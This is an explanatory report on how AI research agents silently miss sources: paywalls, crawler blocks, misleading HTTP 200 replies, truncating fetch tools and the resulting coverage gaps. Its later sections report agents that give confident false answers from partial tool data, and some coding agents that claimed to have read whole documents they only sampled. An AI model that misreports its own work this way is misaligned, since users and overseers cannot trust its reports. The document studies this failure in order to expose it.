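# Research agents that skip sources they cannot read, and how to make the gaps visible

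## What research agents do and what it means to miss a source

A research agent is a language model that searches for sources, opens them and writes a cited report, over many steps and with little human help. Companies also sell these agents as "deep research". A user types a question and, some minutes later, receives a document with headings, links and a list of sources. *Deep Research*, a survey of these systems (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), divides the work into four parts: planning queries, acquiring information, managing the gathered material, and generating the answer. Older systems answered from a few passages fetched from a fixed collection, whereas an agent chooses its own next step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it makes that choice itself.

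The same freedom lets an agent move on to the next search result when it cannot read a source. Access barriers stop an agent from reading a source in full. They include paywalls, logins, blocks on automated visitors, rate limits, unreadable files and dead links. An agent that skips a source because of one may still deliver a report that looks as finished as if it had read everything.

### One run, step by step

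Suppose a hospital asks an agent whether to replace gauze with a new wound dressing, Velan. (The dressing is invented, and so are all the trials of it below.)

The agent starts with a plan that splits the question into smaller ones: whether wounds heal faster under Velan, whether nurses can handle it, and what the guidelines recommend. In ChatGPT, the user can review and change this plan before the research begins, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Some agents write all their sub-questions in a single pass, which is quick but means they can't change the list in response to what they read later. If the plan has no question about infections, the agent will not search for a trial about them, so it misses that trial before sending its first query.

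Next, the agent sends queries to a search engine and gets back titles, links and short snippets. It misses a source at this stage if the search engine does not index it, if the query uses different words from the source, or if the source ranks too low for the agent to notice. When several agents share the work, they can also leave gaps. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that assigns tasks to subagents, which search in parallel. Early on, the lead agent's instructions were too vague. Asked about the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

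Then the agent chooses which results to open. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes an open-source assistant that a laboratory can run on its own machines. The assistant retrieves roughly 100 candidates, gives the model their abstracts in one batch, and selects 25 to 30 for full reading, so it rejects about seventy on their abstracts alone. If it keeps a useless paper, the only harm is an unnecessary read that anyone can see in the log. Discarding a useful one is worse because the mistake is "silent and unrecoverable": to the user, it looks as if the collection had nothing on the subject. Fischer and colleagues therefore set the filter to keep doubtful papers, and the system logs every discard with a reason. The choice can also be biased. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents preferred content farms built to rank well in search engines over academic PDFs and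 personal blogs.

Research agents find a page and open it in separate steps. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, lists three actions that can appear in the log of a run: searching, opening a page, and finding something within a page. *OpenResearcher* (2026) gives its agent the same three tools, since an agent that only searches has to rely on incomplete snippets. Access barriers take effect when the agent tries to open a page. The attempt may end in an explicit error (a loud failure) or return something that looks like the article but isn't (a quiet failure). An agent may also leave links unopened because it has reached a cap on tool calls, which developers can set to limit cost and time.

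An agent that is blocked from reading an article may still write about it, using the abstract, a news story, a similar study or whatever the model remembers of it. This is called substitution, and unless the agent discloses it, a reader will assume from the citation that the agent read the article.

The agent then takes notes, because a model cannot handle dozens of full articles at once. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), each search task includes a short description of what the reader agents should look for. Another agent merges their extracts into a "mini-report", and a writer agent produces the final text. If the description mentions only healing, the reader agents can easily leave out a line about infections deep in a paper on healing time. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues compare passing information between agents to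 a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citations can get corrupted.

When the agent writes, it works mostly from notes. A source with thin notes may get half a sentence or nothing. The text also tends not to show how much of each source the agent read. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a document that cites 100 sources, 70 of which the system saw only as abstracts. Describing it as "synthesised from 100 sources" would overstate the work, so their system records with each citation whether it rests on the full text, an abstract or a snippet.

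The last stage, in systems that have it, is review. Anthropic's lead agent looks over the findings and can send out more subagents, and a separate citation agent then goes through the documents and the report to place the references. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* describes an agent that also iterates before producing its output. A second round of searching can recover a source that the first round lost, but a citation check can't, because it starts from the sentences in the report and none of them are about the article behind the login page. Munin goes further than most systems by marking each sub-question in its plan as open, resolved or unresolvable, so it can tell the user which ones it failed to answer. But a sub-question can be marked resolved even if the agent never read the best source on it.

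According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT users receive a final report with a section of sources used and a history of the agent's activity. The page does not mention a list of sources the agent tried but failed to read.

### Fabrication, misattribution and silent omission

Readers who distrust these reports usually have fabrication or misattribution in mind. In fabrication, the agent invents a source or a fact, such as a Velan trial that nobody ran. In misattribution, the source exists but does not support the claim it is cited for, as when the agent cites a paper on healing time for a claim about price. A third fault, silent omission, occurs when the agent leaves out a relevant source and does not tell the reader that it went unread.

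A reader can catch fabrication by looking the source up, and misattribution by opening it. Automated checks work in much the same way. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, first compare each claim in the report with the documents it cites. If those do not support it, they search everything else the agent retrieved. Support found there makes the error a misattribution, and no support anywhere makes it a fabrication. (Their sense of the word is a little wider than the ordinary one, since it takes in a true statement that nothing in the run backs up.)

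Zhan and colleagues have a category for neglected evidence, and *Time to REFLECT* (2026) also lists "evidence omission" separately from fabrication. Both refer to evidence that the agent collected and then failed to use. Zhan and colleagues treat the search engine as external and examine only what the model does when it plans and summarises, which is reasonable if the aim is to diagnose the model. But their scheme counts a badly worded query as a planning fault and does not record the article that the query failed to retrieve.

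Here is the whole of the agent's report to the hospital, with a link behind each sentence:

> In a 2021 trial with 120 patients, surgical wounds healed two days sooner under Velan than under gauze. A 2022 trial with 90 patients showed a similar gain, and nurses found Velan easier to change. The 2023 national surgical guideline recommends Velan for routine use.

All three links work, and each document supports its sentence. A hospital manager would switch from gauze to Velan. But suppose that in 2025 a subscription journal published a trial with 4,000 patients, in which Velan doubled the rate of deep infections. The agent's search returned the title, but the link led to a login page, so the agent moved on. The hospital should keep using gauze, even though all three sentences are true.

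The 2025 trial is a key source, meaning one whose content could change the conclusion. Many omissions are harmless. Missing a third small trial of healing time, for example, would have made almost no difference to the hospital. An agent that has not read a source is poorly placed to judge whether it is key, although the word "infection" in the title is some reason to think it might be.

Nothing in the three sentences prompts the manager to ask what else there was. *What you see is all there is*, by the Substack writer thecognitivepsychologist, takes its title from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's phrase for the mind's habit of building a coherent story from the information at hand without allowing for what is missing. A deep research report encourages this habit by presenting a partial story as complete.

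### Precision, recall and the missing denominator

The study of search engines has a pair of measures that help to keep these faults apart:

precision = relevant items retrieved ÷ all items retrieved

recall = relevant items retrieved ÷ all relevant items that exist

If a library holds 20 relevant articles and a search returns 10 items, 8 of them relevant, then precision is 8/10, or 80%, and recall is 8/20, or 40%. Precision falls when the search returns irrelevant items, and recall falls when it misses relevant articles.

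Citation accuracy is the share of cited claims that their cited sources support, and source coverage is the share of relevant sources that the agent read. They resemble precision and recall, respectively, but the match is inexact because the first is a share of claims and the second a share of sources. The Velan report's citation accuracy is 3/3. Its source coverage is 3/4 if the only relevant sources are the two small trials, the guideline and the 2025 trial.

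The number of relevant sources, 4, is known only because the example is invented. The manager can measure citation accuracy by counting the report's claims and checking its links, but the report doesn't include the number of relevant sources. Someone has to draw up that list separately, and a person who counts conference abstracts and trials in other languages will get a larger denominator, and so lower coverage for the same run. A coverage figure therefore means little without an account of how the relevant set was drawn up. Even with that account, a figure that sounds respectable can hide an important gap, as in this example, where coverage was 75% but the missing quarter was the part that mattered.

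Ding and colleagues describe a "recall blind spot" in methods that score reports by checking their facts one at a time. These methods don't score claims that the writer omits or states too vaguely to check, so a report can do well while avoiding its hardest claims. They can even reward omission, because an agent that deletes a shaky sentence about a trial it could not open raises its citation accuracy.

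Hirsch and colleagues write that deep research systems have poor "citation recall", which can mislead because the term usually refers to the share of a report's own statements that have adequate citations. That measure covers only statements in the report, and the Velan report would score 100% on it. Source coverage is measured against the documents that exist in the world.

An LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output, does much of this scoring. Anthropic's version is a single call to a model with a list of criteria, and it returns scores between 0 and 1 and a pass or fail. The criteria include citation accuracy and "completeness", which means whether the report deals with every aspect the user requested and is different from coverage. A judge that sees only the question and the finished report is in the same position as the hospital manager.

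### Five ways a source can be absent

"The agent missed it" can describe quite different events. The 2025 trial could have gone missing in any of these ways:

| Status | What happened to the trial | What the agent saw of it |
|---|---|---|
| Never found | No query returned it | Nothing |
| Found but not opened | It came up in the results, but the agent chose other links or ran out of tool calls | The title, perhaps a snippet |
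| Opened but blocked | The link led to a login page | The title, perhaps the abstract |
| Read in part | The text broke off before the infection results | The opening pages |
| Read but left out for a stated reason | The agent excluded it because, say, it tested an older version of the dressing | All of it |

Only the last row is ordinary editorial selection. The agent knew what the trial contained, decided to leave it out and gave its reason, so a reader can disagree with the decision. Without the reason, a reader would find it hard to distinguish that decision from neglect of collected evidence, which *Time to REFLECT* lists as an error. In every other row, the agent left the trial out without knowing what was in it. Skipping a search result because of its title may well be sensible, but the agent is still guessing about a text it has not read.

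Munin's reading tool makes a similar distinction. It reports separately when it read a document and the answer was not there, when it could not parse the file, when several documents matched the reference, when the document was outside the part of the collection it was searching, and when it could not obtain the document. Fischer and colleagues regard only the first as an informative negative. The others are failures that a user or operator can do something about, and a plain "not found" would not distinguish them from the first.

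Human reviewers have kept such counts for years. PRISMA is a reporting standard for systematic reviews, which try to gather all the studies on a question, mostly in medicine. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* asks reviewers to report separately the number of records they identified, records they excluded on title or abstract, reports they could not retrieve, and reports they read and then excluded, with reasons. *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S* explains that the "Reports not retrieved" box covers journals that reviewers could not get through a library, authors who never replied, and broken links. An agent can do the same with a coverage record, a table of the reading status of every source it identified. Sources that no query returned will appear in neither this table nor PRISMA's diagram, and counting them requires a list compiled independently of the run.

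## How much of the record agents cannot read

Before starting a run, a user can roughly estimate how much of the relevant material the agent will be able to open. This depends mostly on the kind of source the question needs. About half of all new scholarly articles require a subscription, and many large news sites block AI companies' crawlers, whereas retailers mostly allow them.

### Journal articles

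The *OA Dashboard* from STM, the academic publishers' trade association, covers the 4.2 million journal articles, reviews and conference papers published in 2025. Publishers made 44% of them free in their final version from the first day (gold open access). A further 3% were free in a repository, often as the author's accepted manuscript (green), and 3% were free on the publisher's website but without a clear or permanent open licence (bronze). Only subscribers and buyers can read the other half, about 2.1 million items. An agent that follows a link to one of these typically gets the title, the abstract and an option to buy the full text.

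Older work is harder to get. According to STM's *Total View*, 70% of items from 2014 were subscription-only, compared with 54% of those from 2024. Suppose a question has 40 relevant articles, 20 from each year. At STM's rates, an agent could open six of the older articles and nine of the newer ones, so it would fail to read 25 even if its search found all 40.

In 2025 the gold open-access share was only one percentage point higher in the social sciences and humanities than in science, technology and medicine, according to STM's *Open Access Uptake by Discipline*. Narrower fields can differ much more. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites open-access rates above 80% in astronomy, tropical medicine and fertility research, but below 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering. Those estimates date from 2018 and are probably too low now, but someone with a question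 about pharmacy still shouldn't assume that half of the literature is readable.

Agents sometimes cite articles that are behind a paywall. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), researchers asked seven deep research agents for papers from before 2005 that measured how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. Of the real papers that the agents cited, 63% were open and 37% were closed. Agents can cite a paper from its index entry or abstract alone, so they may not have read the closed papers in full.

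### Websites that refuse AI crawlers

Most websites have a text file called robots.txt, which lists the automated visitors that may open their pages. *terms.txt* (2026) explains that compliant crawlers follow these rules, but nothing on the server enforces them. FT Strategies' *robots.txt as strategic intent* describes how publishers can enforce restrictions: network services that identify bots and slow or refuse them, demands for payment (the web's error code 402), registration walls, paywalls and truncated feeds. Dead links and unreadable files, such as scans with no text layer, also keep agents from reading sources, though no one intends them to.

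One AI company may run several bots, and a publisher can treat each differently. OpenAI's GPTBot collects training data, its OAI-SearchBot indexes pages for search, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's request calls for it. A research agent depends on the last two kinds, so it loses less than headlines about publishers blocking GPTBot suggest. But more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots with mixed purposes, according to *terms.txt*, so a rule against training can also remove a site from search.

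The table compares three counts of robots.txt rules. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the million most popular websites. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, covers about 500 publishers. FT Strategies examined 70 large publishers that it picked to show a range of practices.

| Sample | Date | Refuse GPTBot | Refuse a bot that serves users' queries |
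|---|---|---|---|
| Top million websites | August–September 2025 | 10.6% | 6.5% (ChatGPT-User) |
| About 500 publishers | November 2026 | 38.1% | 24.8% (ChatGPT-User) |
| 70 large publishers | July 2026 | 56% | 23% (OAI-SearchBot) |

The biggest news sites are even stricter. The marketing-software company BuzzStream checked 100 top news sites in the US and UK and found that 71% blocked at least one bot that fetches pages for live answers, Search Engine Journal reports. Of the 50 biggest sites in the same research, only 24 allowed ChatGPT-User, and 34% blocked all 11 bots that BuzzStream looked at, according to Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*.

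Which newspapers are blocked can also depend on the agent. In IPTC's sample, 18.3% of publishers refuse Claude-User, 7.7% refuse Gemini-Deep-Research and 1.2% refuse Microsoft's bingbot, which also feeds an ordinary search engine.

A user who relies on robots.txt files to predict which sites an agent can read will get some wrong. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) sent requests to news sites under the names of AI crawlers and recorded which servers refused them. Among the sites they classed as reputable, 16.9% refused both of Anthropic's crawlers, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, but fewer than half of those sites had a robots.txt rule blocking them. It is safer to have the agent try to open about ten sources the report is sure to need and check what it receives.

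### Blocked, or just not found

Many articles are closed, but lack of access does not explain everything an agent misses. Weidener and colleagues blame access for the results of a 2025 comparison, although the original comparison points to a different cause.

In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested how well Elicit, a commercial AI research assistant, could find the studies included in four health reviews (two systematic reviews, an umbrella review and a scoping review). They ran the searches in February and March 2025 using the Review mode of Elicit Pro, which ranks papers in the Semantic Scholar index by their titles and abstracts, keeps the top 500 and screens those against inclusion criteria. For each topic, they measured sensitivity (also called recall) against the studies in the original review plus any eligible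 ones that only Elicit had found.

Elicit's sensitivity averaged 39.5%, ranging from 25.5% on physical activity to 69.2% on fertility treatment. The original searches averaged 94.5%. Elicit's precision was higher, at 41.8% compared with 7.55% for the original searches.

The 39.5% is the score of the one tool Lau and Golder tested, Elicit, whose index lists paywalled articles as well as open-access ones. Weidener and colleagues instead present it as the score of "AI literature tools limited to open access". All 21 of the breast-reconstruction studies that Elicit failed to find were in Semantic Scholar, and only seven were open access. Lau and Golder think Elicit's searching is a more likely cause of the misses than a lack of access to journals.

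Adding up their counts for the four reviews gives a rough division of the blame. Elicit missed 125 studies in all:

| What happened to the study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit found it but screened it out | 34 | 27% |
| It was in the index and open, but Elicit did not find it | 51 | 41% |
| It was in the index and closed, and Elicit did not find it | 25 | 20% |
| It was not in the index | 15 | 12% |

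Even if lack of access explained every closed or unindexed study, it would account for only 40 of the 125, about a third. The true share is probably lower, since Elicit ranks papers on titles and abstracts, which are usually free to read. But Elicit might have kept some of the studies it screened out if it had read the full text, because its reasons for excluding them included uncertainty about which outcomes a study had reported.

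The comparison covers four reviews in health research and an early-2025 version of Elicit. The company has since added Boolean searches and searches by MeSH terms, the subject headings that librarians use to index medical papers, and now puts recall at 95%. As searching improves, paywalls should account for a larger share of what goes unread. In *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a review from October 2026, Elicit selected 20 records on young people for full-text screening but had no full text for ten of them. A human reviewer judged six of the ten potentially relevant, obtained them and found that none qualified as direct evidence, so missing them would have made little difference in this case.

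### The Tow Center's test of news search

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports a test of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and link, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

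Together, the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signalled doubt in 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer.

Some tools answered questions about articles from publishers that had disallowed their crawlers, though the researchers expected them to decline. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts it should not have been able to access. The free version identified all ten paywalled articles from National Geographic, which disallowed Perplexity's crawler. Perplexity may have ignored the rule or found the content through other pages that referred to it, and an outside test can't easily determine which. In another case, ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, although USA Today disallowed ChatGPT's crawler.

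Being allowed to crawl a publisher's site did not guarantee a correct answer either. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot, yet it declined more questions than it answered. Ten of them allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer.

The researchers ran each query once and could see robots.txt rules but not server-side blocking. Their error rates describe the products of early 2025. In tests on scholarly references, 2026 systems made up far fewer citations. Five of the seven agents in the calcium-binding study made up none, although 27 of Qwen3.7-Plus's 60 citations were false. Even the leading agent still missed about half of the references that experts had compiled.

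### Why the loss is not random

A publisher can close its whole catalogue to agents with one decision, and its reasons may be related to what the documents contain. The resulting gaps can therefore bias an agent's conclusions, whereas random gaps would only make them less certain.

The share of articles that are open varies with the author's country. *Hybrid Open Access Dashboard* covers 13,019 journals that mix open and subscription articles. In 2024, 19% of their articles worldwide were open, compared with 55.9% of those with a lead author in Germany. An agent that read only the open articles in these journals to find out how hospitals treat wounds would learn a disproportionate amount about German hospitals. Money also matters, because many open journals charge authors a fee. Weidener and colleagues cite an estimate that authors in high-income countries write about 80% of the articles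 published with such a fee.

Access also varies by type of source. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that just under 60% of the top 500 news sites block AI bots, compared with under 10% of the top retailers. An agent asked whether a pushchair is safe could therefore read nearly every shop's page for it but miss many of the news reports of a recall.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found a worrying skew towards misinformation in the news sites that agents are allowed to read. They compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI bot, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites disallowed ChatGPT-User, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites.

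Suppose a search about a vaccine rumour returns 20 pages from reputable sites and five from misinformation sites, and the agent obeys robots.txt. At those rates it can open about 11 of the 20 and probably all of the five. Misinformation then makes up nearly a third of what the agent reads, compared with a fifth of the search results. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues say the gap may reflect popularity, since popular sites have more resources for managing crawlers, but the agent's reading would be just as lopsided if they are right.

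The effect of age is less clear. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a finding by Poe and Dryer that AI-written literature reviews have a "missing middle": they cite a few foundational articles from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster from 2023 onwards, with little in between. Poe and Dryer blame publishers' firewalls, but paywalls alone would not explain why the reviews still cite articles from the 1980s. Those articles may appear because so many later papers repeat their content.

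Models seem to cite famous papers disproportionately. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited references from ten language models. The genuine references had a median of between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with medians of between 50 and 100 for the fields concerned. Between 77.3% and 91.8% of the genuine references were open access, compared with 50–55% of the published literature. A bias towards open-access papers and a bias towards famous ones would both tend to leave out a recent, little-cited trial in a subscription journal.

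### Claims that something is new

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) discuss how unreadable sources affect claims of novelty. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, mostly in optimisation theory and physical science, and told them to make progress. The agents also searched the literature to see whether their results were already known, and some were.

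Calling a result new means claiming that no earlier document contains it, but a search can support that claim only for the documents the agent could read. Gusev and Bernal Neira therefore hold that "new" means only "not found in what was within reach at the time", and that the verdict can change when more of the literature becomes readable. They apply this to their own results too.

The less of the record an agent can read, the less an empty search shows that a result is unpublished. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone has already published a result, and the agent can read half of the places where it might be and would find it if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 18% (0.15 ÷ 0.85). If the agent could read 90% of those places, it would fall to about 4% (0.03 ÷ 0.73). The same reasoning applies to any claim of absence, such as a statement that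 no trial has linked Velan to infections.

Limited access also restricts the work agents can build on. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents took their problems and techniques from the papers they had collected, so a problem that appeared only in a closed paper stayed unsolved. Gusev and Bernal Neira call such a paper "public in name only" and argue that work presented as public knowledge should be readable by everyone and by machines.

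Gusev and Bernal Neira acknowledge that human researchers can't compare a result with papers they haven't read either. But a university library gives human researchers access to more papers than agents have. Open access alone would not make novelty claims safe, since Elicit missed 51 studies that were both open access and in its index.

### How far open copies and licences narrow the gap

"Public in name only" is a little too strong, because agents can still get paywalled work by other routes, the simplest being a free copy. STM's figures suggest that free copies help only modestly, since green and bronze copies raised the readable share for 2025 from 44% to 50%. The estimate that half of new articles are closed already accounts for these copies.

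Agents can also get findings from closed articles second-hand. *The machine use of human beings* (2026) describes "human mining", in which a researcher with a subscription reads a closed article and restates its findings in an open one that machines can read. The paper argues that this has largely eroded the advantage of subscription access. That may be true of well-known results, but the open article passes on only part of the original, and no one has had time to restate a trial published last month. An agent that relies on the restatement is also substituting it for the original.

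Experts who examined an AI-written review of cross-education, in which training one limb strengthens the other, found little sign that these routes had made up the difference. Their paper, *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, reports that the model used mostly free-to-read articles and almost nothing from subscription journals.

Licences let some agents read some publishers' content. FT Strategies found public evidence of 48 relationships between publishers and technology companies, covering 30 publishers' sites, but only 30 of the 48 concern AI or AI search. The contracts can name the products that may use the content, so a deal that covers ChatGPT may not cover an agent a hospital has built for itself. Users also cannot tell from robots.txt whether a licence exists. El País disallows Perplexity's crawler even though the newspaper's owner has a partnership with Perplexity, and the articles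 may reach Perplexity through a private feed.

A licence doesn't ensure that the tool will find the article, either. The San Francisco Chronicle allowed OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner, Hearst, had a content deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the newspaper in the Tow Center's test.

Scholarly publishing is slowly opening, but news sites are restricting AI bots more. The share of reputable news sites that disallow at least one AI bot rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, according to Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues. A user whose question depends on journalism should therefore check the agent's access before each run, even if it could open the same newspapers a year ago.

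## Recognising a retrieval that failed or came back incomplete

An agent can disclose a gap only if something in the run detects that a page did not arrive or arrived incomplete. When the agent in the Velan example follows the link to the 2025 trial, the journal's server returns a three-digit status code and usually some text, either of which can be misleading.

### What a site sends back

Some HTTP status codes show that a retrieval failed. A 401 means that the server requires a login, 402 that it requires payment, 403 that it refuses the request, and 429 that the visitor has sent too many requests. A 404 or 410 means that the page is missing. A program can recognise all of these failures from the code alone, but the code doesn't always show the reason. A 403 could mean that the page requires a subscription, that the site bans bots, or that the visitor is in the wrong country.

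An HTTP status code of 200, or "OK", means only that the server sent something. It could be the article, a login form, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out), an empty page, or the article's opening paragraphs followed by an offer to subscribe.

Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured how often a 200 status is misleading. In October 2026, Zhang requested 7,293 pages with a simple program that downloads them without running their scripts, and again with a full browser. The simple program got a 401, 403 or 429 for 21.5% of the pages and a 200 for 60.2%. But 20.9% of the pages returned with a 200 lacked the main content, according to a language model's labels.

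The table sorts all 4,560 replies with a 200 status code. About 170 of them were replies to requests for addresses that Zhang had made up to test whether sites return an error for a page that doesn't exist. Of the sites that responded to this test, 13.1% returned a 200, so an invented link can appear to work.

| What the reply held | Example | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| The main content | An article or a product description | 3,575 |
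| An empty frame | Menus and the word "Loading", with the text due to arrive by script | 354 |
| An error message or a different page | The site's homepage in place of an article | 341 |
| A test for bots | A CAPTCHA | 159 |
| A refusal | A notice that the site does not serve the visitor's location | 83 |
| A placeholder | A web address with no real site behind it | 27 |
| A consent wall | A privacy notice in front of the article | 21 |

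The results were worse for the 4,795 sources cited in ExpertQA, a set of answers that experts checked in 2023. These were the pages most like those a research agent reads. Only 52.1% of them returned an HTTP 200 status, and 23.2% of those were unusable, so the simple program got usable text from about 40% of the cited pages. Some of the rest had disappeared since 2023.

Four sites, Scribd, MDPI, BioMed Central and Springer, accounted for 67% of the bot tests and refusals that Zhang found among the cited sources. MDPI and BioMed Central publish open-access journals, so an agent may be unable to retrieve an article that STM counts as free.

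These rates are rough. When a second model reviewed a sample, the unusable share in one part of the data fell from 25.5% to 20.0%. Zhang also fetched everything from one location, with a client that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. An agent that identifies itself as a bot may be refused more often.

Zhang's scheme has no category for paywalls. It detects partial content by comparing what the simple program received with what the browser received. If a journal sends both only the abstract and one paragraph, the versions match and the page can pass as complete. The true share of 200 responses that hide missing text is therefore probably higher for subscription journals and newspapers.

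### What fetch tools pass on to the model

The model usually does not see the server's reply. A fetch tool requests the page, converts it to text and returns the result, losing some information along the way.

Anthropic's developer guide *Web fetch tool* lists eight error codes. One of them, `url_not_accessible`, covers any HTTP error, so Claude cannot tell from it whether a page requires a login or no longer exists. Because the error arrives in a response with HTTP status 200, a developer who monitors only status codes would count it as a success. A successful fetch can also be incomplete, because the tool does not run scripts and shortens any document that exceeds a limit the developer can set. The result contains the address, the content and the time of retrieval, but the guide lists no field that shows whether the tool cut the text.

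Google's tool has a more useful set of statuses. *UrlContextResult* lists success, error, unsafe content and, separately, paywall. According to *URL context*, each address gets its own status, and the tool does not support pages behind a paywall or login. But the paywall status does not always appear when it might be expected. In 2025, sseo posted the result for a Reuters article in *Error from testing URL Context Tool*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The status was the general error, and the model could only suggest a paywall, a login or some other restriction as possible causes. Someone who replied also guessed at a paywall or access restriction.

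Tools can also lose text from pages that are open to everyone. *Platform Comparisons*, from the independent project Agent Ecosystem Testing, covers six products in 2026, several of them coding assistants. Claude's fetch tool stopped at about 20,700 characters (roughly 3,400 words, including menus) even when the tester had set no limit. Many research articles are longer than that. Cursor returned from 28 to more than 240 kilobytes, depending on the method it picked, and its agents did not report the cuts. Windsurf's agents often read short documents in full but only sampled very long ones, and they often reported that they had read everything. The project found no fixed limit in Google's or OpenAI's tools.

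Models are poor at working out what went wrong from the text they receive. In Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Claude-interpreted vs Raw*, Claude attributed missing content to scripts that the tool had not run. This was partly right, but Claude did not detect that the tool had also cut the page at 20,696 characters. Claude also estimated the length of another page at about 14,000 characters when it had received 25,925. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* shows that when the limit was low, the tool filled it with the navigation menu and stopped in the middle of a link, before the article began.

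*Needle in the Web* (2025) tested three open-source agents, and all of them often got empty replies or errors instead of full pages, even from popular sites such as CNN. The databases that agents query can also fail without returning an error. According to *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), 11 of 15 public research databases responded to at least one plausible mistake with results that looked normal. They ignored a misnamed filter, for example, or cut a page of results short. An agent that tried to limit its search to trials from 2025 might not detect that the filter had no effect.

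A small loss at this stage can grow if a tool returns partial output and the agent treats it as complete evidence, which *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) calls "silent amplification". Two fault-injection studies, in which researchers break an agent's tools on purpose, measured how often agents make this mistake.

### False answers from partial data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents 30 tasks that each required two to seven tool calls, such as reading files, querying a database or requesting data from a small web server. In each faulted run, one of nine faults occurred at a particular call. Some faults could clear on a retry and others were permanent, but every task had another route to the right answer. Four agents, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 faulted runs.

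Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each final answer with the known correct one. Each answer counted as correct, false, or an honest failure, in which the agent reported that it could not get the data or gave no result. Kaynar and colleagues call the false answers "fabricated", but many were wrong conclusions from real data. In one run, a file tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

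| Fault | Correct | False answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required (401) | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program stopped with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
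| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| All faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Partial data produced more than twice as many false answers as any other fault. The 38.3% is probably an underestimate, since it includes at least 84 runs in which the fault fired but changed nothing, for instance when the data had only one row.

The rate of false answers also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 gave false answers in 5.5% of its runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly as many tasks right as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% against 67.6%) but gave false answers in 19.0% of its runs, so models with similar success rates can differ widely in how often they give false answers. Even DeepSeek-V4 gave false answers in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

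The faults in the table also struck different tools, and some cleared on a retry, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on 27 of the tasks. They kept the tool, timing and persistence of the fault the same and varied only the content that came back. Agents gave a false answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit denial. For DeepSeek-V4, the rate was 25% with partial data and zero with a denial. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, hardly benefited from a denial, with a rate of 33% against 37% for partial data.

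### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that when a permanent fault produced a visible error, agents that retried more gave false answers less often. Agents that retried the same call three or more times gave false answers in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%. Those that retried once or not at all gave false answers in 20.7% of runs.

When agents received partial or malformed data, they rarely tried again. In 554 of the 609 runs where such a fault occurred, the agent repeated the call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for when an agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first arrives, without retrying or flagging it, and builds an answer on it. Partial data is harder to recognise as a failure than an access denial, because half a sales table still looks like a sales table.

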